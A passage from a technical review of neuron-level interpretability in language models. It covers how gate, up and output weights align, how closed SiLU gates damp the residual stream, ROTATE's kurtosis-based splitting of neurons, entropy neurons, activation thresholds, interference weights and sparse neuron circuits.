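In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write to a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches 50%. More than four-fifths of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In the late layers, the few neurons that write to a direction they read are often proportional change or depletion neurons. All 12 models broadly follow the same pattern, with a median cosine between w_up and w_out that is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Individual models depart from this pattern in places. In Yi-6B, for example, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, but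 the next layers have almost none until they reappear around layer 11.

This trend across layers is roughly the reverse of GPT-2's, where opposed input and output weights are most common in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that findings from older models may not apply to gated ones.

The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. In OLMo-7B, whose residual stream has a width of 4,096, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations above the chance level of zero. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 counts as "orthogonal" even though that value is very unlikely to arise by chance. The plots of single layers show no cluster around zero. Many "orthogonal output" neurons belong to clusters centred on positive or negative values, so they also add to or take from what they read, but less strongly.

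At the other end, cosines close to 1 are almost absent, as in GPT-2. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that most enrichment neurons add something related to what they detect, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", rather than just repeating it. Earlier research on how language models recall facts had described early layers adding related attributes to the representation of a subject. Gerstner and Schütze propose that conditional enrichment neurons do this, but they had not yet tested the idea by removing the neurons.

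### Two perpendicular vectors, one concept

In most neurons w_gate and w_up are close to perpendicular, which seems to suggest that the neuron combines two unrelated conditions. But two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. Let w_gate = (1, 0), w_up = (0, 1) and u = (1, 1), where u represents some concept. Each of the two input vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with u, although their cosine with each other is 0. (This is the highest value both can reach, since the squares of two perpendicular vectors' cosines with a third add up to at most 1.)

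Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and explain that it could help the neuron detect the concept more precisely. If both input vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a large positive activation for inputs anywhere in the right half of the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both entries of the input must be positive, which holds in only a quarter of the plane.

An OLMo-7B neuron in layer 25 seems to work this way. All three of its vectors have city-related tokens near the top of their lists, although w_up has a fairly low cosine with the other two. It is active on "Paris". If the gate opens but w_up·x doesn't indicate that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes related non-city readings, such as the French government.

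The class names can be misleading. For example, one neuron in layer 29 is classed as conditional depletion because its output weights point towards "these" and both its input vectors point away from it. Yet it activates most strongly when "these" is missing from the stream and words like "nowadays" are present. It then promotes "these", as in "these days", so it depletes the absence of "these". The neuron is also close to the boundary between classes. The cosine between its w_gate and w_out is −0.4992, and at −0.5 it would have been a plain depletion neuron.

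These readings come from neurons that Gerstner and Schütze chose because they looked interpretable. They warn that similarity between weights isn't the same as similarity in meaning.

### The "again" neuron

Neuron 9634 in OLMo-7B's last layer, layer 31, is a depletion neuron with unusually clear weights. In one of its two equivalent sign versions, w_out points towards "again" while w_gate and w_up both point away from it. The cosine similarity is 0.72 between w_gate and w_up, and −0.85 between w_up and w_out.

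In the texts that Gerstner and Schütze used for GLUScope, w_gate·x was positive and w_up·x negative on 67.7% of tokens, so their signs matched on at most 32.3%. If inputs were spread evenly over all directions, the cosine of 0.72 between w_gate and w_up would give matching signs 75% of the time.

The prediction failed because real inputs aren't spread evenly. For example, the vectors w_gate = (5, 2) and w_up = (5, −2) also have a cosine of 0.72. If the normalised stream is usually close to (0, 1), then w_gate·x is about 2 and w_up·x is about −2, so their signs nearly always differ. The high cosine comes from the first coordinate, where the stream stays near zero, but the signs depend mostly on the second, where the two weights are opposite. Detecting this requires information about the stream as well as the weights.

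When the gate is open and w_up·x is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of w_out, which lowers the logit of "again". In the examples where it did this most strongly, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron may be ruling out "again" as a similar but wrong candidate, which fits the depletion label.

On another 17.3% of tokens, both values were negative, which makes the activation positive. The neuron then does the opposite, adding w_out and reinforcing "again". For example, if w_up·x is −4, changing w_gate·x from 1 to −1 moves the activation from −2.92 to 1.08. The largest activations of this kind often came just before "again" or where it would have been plausible, such as after "once".

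Researchers had often treated GELU and SiLU as practically the same as ReLU, but this neuron is a counterexample. The Wasserstein neurons that Kong and colleagues studied are also counterexamples. The similar inputs they separate involve syntactic tokens.

### What closed gates do to the whole stream

In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) added up the same reversal over all the neurons in a layer and found that it determines much of what gated MLPs do. They started from Patrawala and colleagues' (2025) finding that, in many models, what one layer adds to the residual stream points partly against what the previous layer added. Patrawala and colleagues had interpreted this as each layer proposing features and the next layer rejecting the unsuitable ones.

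To see how a layer responds to a direction, add a small vector δ to the stream, perpendicular to it, so that the number s by which RMSNorm divides barely changes. Write z for w_gate·x and g for the gain, which is not folded into the weights here. To first order, what the neuron writes changes by

[SiLU′(z) (w_up·x) (g ⊙ w_gate)·δ + SiLU(z) (g ⊙ w_up)·δ] w_out / s

The part of this change that lies along δ shows whether the neuron amplifies δ or works against it. Averaged over all directions for a δ of length 1 in a stream of width d, it is approximately

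[SiLU′(z) (w_up·x) (g ⊙ w_gate)·w_out + SiLU(z) (g ⊙ w_up)·w_out] / (s d)

The matrix of all such first-order responses is the layer's Jacobian, and this average is its trace divided by d. The trace depends on the weights through dot products that include the gain. Cosines would discard the weights' lengths, which matter because a neuron with long weights contributes more to the sum than one with short weights. The gain can also give the dot product the opposite sign from the cosine. For w_up = (1, 1) and w_out = (2, −1), the cosine is 0.32, but with a gain of (0.2, 2) the dot product is −1.6.

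The formula also shows where w_gate·w_out matters. It appears multiplied by w_up·x, so a rescaling by c cancels there as well.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a neuron strengthening if (g ⊙ w_up)·w_out is positive and weakening otherwise. This is a much looser test than a cosine threshold of 0.5. In the middle layers of ten gated models, 53% to 91% of neurons were strengthening. But 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token, meaning w_gate·x was zero or negative. SiLU(z) is then slightly negative, and the second term changes sign. If (g ⊙ w_up)·w_out is 1, the term in the brackets is 1.76 for z = 2 and −0.27 for z = −1.

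Each neuron with a closed gate has a small effect, but there are thousands of them. On average, the next MLP subtracted 15% to 46% of a random direction's size. Strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for at least 59% of this damping in every model. In Llama-3.2-1B, they contributed 0.470 of damping and strengthening neurons with open gates offset 0.034, with a total of 0.455 across all neurons. The effect varied a lot between directions, and the MLPs shrank 62% to 78% of them and amplified the rest.

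In all ten models, the MLP damped the vector that the previous layer had just written slightly less than the vector that layer had written at another token. This is evidence against the idea that the next layer picks out and damps unsuitable proposals from the previous one, although the tests used whole vectors and could miss individual features.

Ungated models also damp the average direction, but mainly through active neurons whose w_in and w_out point in opposing directions. This is because the slope of the activation function takes the place of SiLU(z) in an ungated neuron, and GELU's slope is never below −0.13. The median cosine in the middle layers was −0.36 in Pythia-160M and −0.10 in GPT-2, compared with 0.37 in Llama-3.2-1B, a gated model that damps the same direction. OLMo-1B, also gated, changed how it damps during training. Early on, its median cosine was −0.30 and most of the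 damping came from open weakening neurons. By the end, the median was 0.04 and closed strengthening neurons supplied the larger part.

The shares of strengthening neurons and closed gates don't determine how large the damping is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had 78% strengthening neurons and 74% closed gates, both within the range of the other models. Its average damping was only 0.063, and its adjacent layers wrote in similar directions.

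### Retraining without the negative part

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether the negative gate values cause the opposition between layers by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens. They multiplied the negative part of SiLU by a factor that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the closed gates' values became exactly zero. They also trained a control copy on the same batches with SiLU unchanged.

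| | Before | Control | Negative part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between adjacent layers' writes | −0.184 | −0.170 | 0.021 |
| Damping of the previous layer's write | 0.336 | 0.320 | −0.002 |
| Loss | 2.685 | 2.723 | 2.888 |

Three runs with different batch orders agreed closely. The opposition between layers disappeared along with the negative gate values, and further training alone didn't remove it in the control run. The edited model still worked, but its perplexity was about 18% higher than the control's. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single run gave the same result, with the cosine rising from −0.222 to 0.148 and a larger increase in loss.

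### Do enrichment neurons enrich?

Since most gates are closed at any given token, neurons with enriching weights usually subtract a little from the direction they read. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the cosine similarity of w_up and w_out and how often the gate is open, so the gates of neurons with the most enriching weights tend to open least often.

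The proposal about factual recall could still be right. A conditional enrichment neuron might add a lot of "Dublin" on the rare tokens where its gate opens, yet barely change an average over random directions. But the large number of such neurons in the early-middle layers isn't evidence that those layers strengthen what is already in the residual stream. On average over directions, gated MLPs in the middle layers weaken it.

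Experiments with models trained from scratch also make it less clear why the weights align at all. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained pairs of small gated models that differed only in whether SiLU kept its negative part. In models with 51 million parameters, 79% of middle-layer neurons were strengthening with the negative part and about 45% without it. In a pair with 125 million parameters, the shares were 78% and 23%. The losses were practically the same with and without the negative part.

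In these models, the alignment between w_up and w_out depended on the small negative values that closed gates let through. If training had aligned them mainly so that open neurons could add to what they detect, the alignment should have appeared in both versions. Once formed, however, the alignment can persist without those negative values. Two public versions of Llama-2-7B, in which ReLU replaced SiLU and training then continued, kept median cosines of 0.30 and 0.27, against 0.32 in the original, but their layers' average damping of the stream was only about a tenth as large.

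## Do readings from weights hold up when the model is run?

Readings from weights predict behaviour better than chance, but many individual readings fail. In a 2026 test on 400 neurons, 46% to 71% of the descriptions built from input weights, depending on the layer, correctly predicted which sentences would activate the neuron. Even correct arithmetic on a neuron's weights can mislead, because the neuron's effect also depends on the final normalisation, the average state of the residual stream and everything else that influences the prediction of the next token.

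### Splitting a neuron into components

A neuron's token list is hard to interpret when the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it handles several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues try to split each of a neuron's weight vectors into components that concern one concept each. Their method, ROTATE, needs only the weights and the unembedding vectors.

ROTATE searches for components with high kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Take the dot products of a weight vector w with all token vectors u_t, and let m and D be their mean and standard deviation. The kurtosis is the average over all tokens of

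((w·u_t − m)/D)⁴

minus 3, which makes it 0 for a normal distribution. If 50,000 dot products follow a normal distribution and we move just 50 of them to 10 standard deviations above the mean, the kurtosis rises from 0 to about 7.7. A high value therefore means that the vector singles out a few tokens and treats the rest much alike.

Kurtosis stays the same under every exact rescaling of a ReLU or gated neuron. The fraction in its formula is the standard score from the comparison of dot products and cosines. Positive rescaling doesn't change this score, and the fourth power removes any change of sign.

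Some evidence links high kurtosis to neurons that encode a single concept. Hong and colleagues had earlier identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that strongly encode one concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

ROTATE works as follows:

1. Reflect w to get a vector v of the same length that points in another direction.
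2. Adjust the reflection by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(v, w), where λ sets the weight of the kurtosis term.
3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel".
4. Mask the tokens whose dot products with v are furthest from the mean, so that the next search has to find others.
5. Repeat until there are 50 channels.

One reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so the search could reach every direction. The cosine term keeps the search close to w. Without that term, ROTATE could return any direction with high kurtosis, whether or not the neuron uses it. Kurtosis and cosine don't depend on length, so a rescaled copy of the neuron has the same channels, apart from their length and possibly their sign. Runs from four random starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

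Most of the channels' top tokens are far from the top of the neuron's own token list. In 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of these tokens ranked below the first 200 in the list for the whole weight vector, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. Such a token has little weight in the whole vector's reading because the components' contributions to the dot product cancel. For example, w = (1, 1) has a dot product of 0 with the token vector (1, −1), but its component (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with it. Only experiments can show whether the model ever uses such a component separately.

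### Do the components predict what activates a neuron?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it. For the input side, they split each neuron's w_gate into channels. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 neutral ones. A channel counted as faithful if the fitting sentences produced significantly higher peak activations in the neuron than the neutral ones did.

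The baselines used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned features. For each neuron, the researchers took the features most similar to w_gate and tested those features' descriptions in the same way.

| Share of faithful descriptions | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
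| ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder features, described the same way | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder features, existing descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did best in every layer, but more than half of its descriptions failed in Gemma. The scores also don't come from weights alone. ROTATE finds the channels without any text, but the model that described them was given both each channel's top tokens and passages that strongly activated it. One baseline's descriptions also used both, so that comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how well someone could describe a channel from a list of tokens alone.

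A smaller test used a method closer to plain vocabulary projection. For 20 Gemma neurons, the researchers treated the top 50 tokens of w_gate as the first channel, the next 50 as the second, and so on. Only 10% of these channels were faithful, which is below chance. That figure includes channels from further down the list, so the first 50 tokens may be more informative than it suggests.

Another test measured how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. A language model was given a passage that strongly activated the neuron, along with the description of the best-matching channel and four descriptions from other neurons. It chose the right description 49% to 60% of the time with ROTATE and 36% to 49% with the autoencoders. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

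Removing the best-matching channel from w_gate brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the passages assigned to that channel, while removing other channels left it almost unchanged. The design partly explains this result, because the researchers assigned each passage to the channel with the largest dot product with the residual stream, and removing a channel subtracts its share of the neuron's response.

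### The output side is less well tested

Avrahamy and colleagues applied Patchscopes to w_out. They gave the model a prompt that makes it repeat words, replaced the internal vector of the last word with a multiple of w_out, and let the model continue. If the model processes the vector as a word, the continuation should show what the vector encodes. They then removed one channel from w_out and counted how often that channel's top 50 tokens still appeared.

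These tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. When the researchers removed a different channel of the same neuron, the tokens appeared 14% to 24% more often on average, with large differences between cases. In one Gemma neuron, removing a channel for "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't" reduced the share of such tokens from about 18% to 2%.

This shows that the model can decode separate concepts from the vector, but not that the neuron promotes them in ordinary text. Gemma's output weight vectors have lengths of about 0.5 to 2, and its token embeddings about 100 to 150, so Avrahamy and colleagues multiplied w_out by up to 400 and inserted it before the first layer. A neuron in layer 18 normally adds a much smaller vector to a residual stream that already contains much other information, and only later layers can use it. They did not measure how removing output channels changes the model's predictions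 on normal text.

A judge model compared complete ROTATE neuron descriptions, built from the channels of both input vectors, with descriptions from an existing method based on activating texts. On moderately strong activations in Llama, it preferred the ROTATE descriptions in 63% to 69% of cases. Some of these descriptions list many unrelated topics, though, which gives them more chances to match a passage.

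ROTATE can find only components that align with tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it misses, for example, neurons that regulate the model's confidence.

### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

A neuron's direct contribution to a logit is a(w_out·û_t)/s, where s is the final normalisation's divisor. We can treat s as fixed for most neurons, but entropy neurons work mainly by changing it.

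*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* examined neurons with large weights, which weight decay would tend to shrink if they weren't useful. Most of these neurons responded to the start of a text. But neuron 945 in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model had the 15th-largest weights in the model and the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron, so vocabulary projection would suggest that it does almost nothing. Fixing its activation at higher values made the final LayerNorm divide by a much larger number. The model's predictions became less certain, but the correct token's rank hardly changed.

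Suppose the final stream has two entries, the model uses RMSNorm, and two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The stream (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5, which gives logits of 1.4 and −1.4 and a probability of 94% for the first token. A neuron then adds (0, 6), which has a dot product of 0 with both token vectors. This changes the stream to (7, 7), whose root mean square is 7, so the logits shrink to 1 and −1 and the first token's probability falls to 88%.

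Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely to directions in the residual stream that barely affect any logit. About a dozen of the stream's 768 independent directions are of this kind.

To measure how much of an effect goes through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in loss. They then repeated this with s frozen at its original value. If TE is the total effect and DE the direct effect with s frozen, the share that goes through the normalisation is

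1 − DE/TE

Freezing s made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer. It made a large difference for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. One of these neurons made the model less confident when a passage repeated itself. Holding its activation down in such passages reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of the predictions by up to 70%.

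### Does the search for entropy neurons depend on scale?

The initial search does depend on scale, because it selects neurons with large weights. Moving scale from w_out to the input weights could make the search miss an entropy neuron. In GPT-2, this rescaling would barely change what the neuron adds when it is strongly active. In LLaMA2, which has gated neurons, it need not change the model at all.

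The measures that confirm an entropy neuron don't have this problem. To check for a weak effect on the logits, Stolfo and colleagues divided each dot product by the lengths of w_out and the token's vector before computing the variance. They also calculated what fraction of w_out's length lies in directions that the unembedding maps to roughly zero. Rescaling changes neither number, and it doesn't change 1 − DE/TE either if the exchange is exact. In LLaMA2 7B, they identified a distinct group of entropy neurons from that fraction and 1 − DE/TE, without using w_out's length.

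However, the direction of w_out doesn't show how much a neuron adds. A neuron that writes only to ignored directions may also add almost nothing. To tell whether it does, we need the size of w_out multiplied by the activation, or a direct measurement of the total effect.

Stolfo and colleagues also found a neuron in Pythia 410M whose effect is easy to misread from its weights. A higher activation moves the model's predictions closer to the tokens' overall frequencies, even though the neuron's output weights lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones. This happens because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur, and the neuron corrects for that. Its dot products have the right signs, but whether it moves the predictions toward or away from the token frequencies depends on what the rest of the model predicts.

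### When does a neuron fire?

It seems natural to read the bias b as a neuron's threshold, since the pre-activation is w_in·x + b. This would work if w_in·x averaged zero. But the normalised stream has a large component that is nearly the same at every position. If x̄ is the average of x over many texts, the neuron's average pre-activation is exactly

w_in·x̄ + b

Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured both terms in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GELU neurons. In layer 10, the median of w_in·x̄ was −1.23 and the median of b was −0.02. Across four layers, the first term was typically 48 to 56 times as large as the second, and it was larger in over 99.9% of neurons. Most neurons are off by default because their input weights point slightly away from the average stream.

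The cosine similarity between w_in and x̄ is typically only 0.07 to 0.12 in absolute value, but x̄ is long, so the dot product is still large. A researcher looking for strong matches would probably ignore a cosine this small.

The average pre-activation also ranked neurons by how often they fired, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Tuomi points out that this is weak evidence, since almost any distribution with a lower mean is positive less often. Shuffling the averages among the neurons and recalculating how often each would fire still gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Replacing x̄ with random vectors of the same length was a stronger check, and it reduced the correlation to below 0.1 in a typical draw.

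The causal evidence comes from experiments that change the stream before it enters a layer. The table gives results for layer 10, where about 1% of activations normally exceed 0.5. In the table, "the average direction" means the stream's average direction before normalisation, which is close to the direction of x̄.

| Change to the stream | Change in share of activations above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Remove its component along the average direction | +8.6 percentage points |
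| Double that component | −0.9 |
| Remove the same amount along a random direction | +0.15 |
| Move the component to a random direction | +7.8 |
| Move it to layer 18's average direction (cosine 0.94) | +0.3 |

Removing the component also shortens the residual stream vector, so LayerNorm then scales up the rest of it. Moving the component to a random direction instead keeps the length about the same, and many neurons still fired, so the component's original direction keeps them off.

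An unusual but real input had a similar effect. When Tuomi fed Phi-2 a single token repeated over and over, the share of layer 24 neurons with positive activations rose from 9% to 79%. So the threshold depends partly on the kind of text. The cosine with the average stream for prose was about 0.8 for the average stream for code, but close to 0 for that of the repeated token.

### Why OPT is different

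Tuomi found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where the first term was 15 to 18 times as large as the bias, and in Pythia 1.4B, where it was 38 to 43 times as large. The gates in Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama have no bias, so w_gate·x̄ sets the whole threshold.

The two OPT models were the exceptions. Their average component also lowers the pre-activation, by about 0.5 to 0.6, but the learned bias β of their LayerNorm raises it by about the same amount. OPT uses ReLU, but Tuomi tested no other ReLU models, so the cause could be the activation function or something else about how Meta trained OPT.

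This case also shows that the size of the bias depends on how the weights are written, even when the model's behaviour is the same. In OPT, folding β into the next layer adds about 0.5 to 0.6 to the typical bias. The neurons then look as if they were on by default, although the average stream cancels the addition. In the GELU models of the same comparison, β strengthens the inhibition by 7% to 26%, so folding makes the bias larger in magnitude and Tuomi's ratio smaller. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, in contrast, multiplies both terms of the ratio equally and leaves it unchanged.

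A researcher can correct for the average stream with just one vector per layer, because all neurons in a layer share the same x̄. That vector is enough to calculate the average pre-activation of every neuron in the layer. Getting it still requires running the model on suitable text, and an average doesn't show which texts activate a neuron.

### Connections that the model doesn't use

A large dot product between a neuron and a token may also be a side effect of overlap between token vectors. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 token vectors in a 768-dimensional residual stream, so they can't all be perpendicular. A neuron that raises one token's logit will therefore also change many others a little, and a polysemantic neuron does this for several concepts at once.

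In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how common such side effects are. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, ReLU neurons and no normalisation. Since its neurons were likely to be polysemantic, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder that had 4,096 features that were easier to interpret. They then calculated the direct connection between every pair of units, such as a token and a logit or a feature and a logit, which gave about 331 million connections.

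When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection does raise the logit of "utions" every time "IN" appears, which can only make the predictions worse, but other parts of the model outweigh its effect.

The researchers scored connections in two ways. A connection's effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities. For a connection of size w from a unit with activation s to token j, it is half the average over texts of

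w² s² p_j(1 − p_j)

where p_j is the token's probability. A connection of size 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 is thus almost 180 times less effective than a connection of size 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2, if s is the same. Rescaling the unit doesn't change its effectiveness. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the connection is removed.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, while removing connections by size raised it far more. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 40% were harmful, and the rest had no effect. Together, the helpful connections reduced the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. Just 2.4% of the connections accounted for 90% of the benefit.

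Large connections sometimes matter as much as their size suggests. One feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, and these connections were very helpful. But size alone didn't distinguish such cases from "utions".

We can't apply these percentages to neurons in large models, because the connections are between tokens and transcoder features, the model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. But the same formula does apply to a neuron's direct effect, where s is the neuron's activation and w is its dot product with a token, divided by the final normalisation if there is one. A token at the top of a neuron's list matters little if it is never a plausible next token when the neuron fires.

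### Small circuits made of neurons

Individual neurons may still be useful units to study despite these results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a few neurons can account for a specific behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, matches verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

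For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly the activation affects the choice of verb. This score doesn't depend on the neuron's scale either. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and checked how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 preserved the preference almost completely, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Here, using the output entries required circuits about 100 times larger.

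The same approach worked for questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 seemed to help the model name a capital. Changing only how strongly this neuron activated made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 such questions.

The results of Turner and colleagues and Arora and colleagues are compatible because they measured different things. Turner and colleagues looked at each connection across all kinds of text and found that most mattered little. Arora and colleagues found a few neurons that mattered a lot when they looked at activations in a few types of sentence. A neuron can be important for verb agreement but also have unrelated functions in other text and many dot products that never affect a prediction.

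The circuit result supports treating a single neuron as a meaningful unit in a particular task, but the interference result is a reason not to trust every token on a neuron's list. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons by running the model and used descriptions based on texts that activated them. In the Dallas example, they started with 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They did not test whether the neurons' weights alone would have revealed the same roles.
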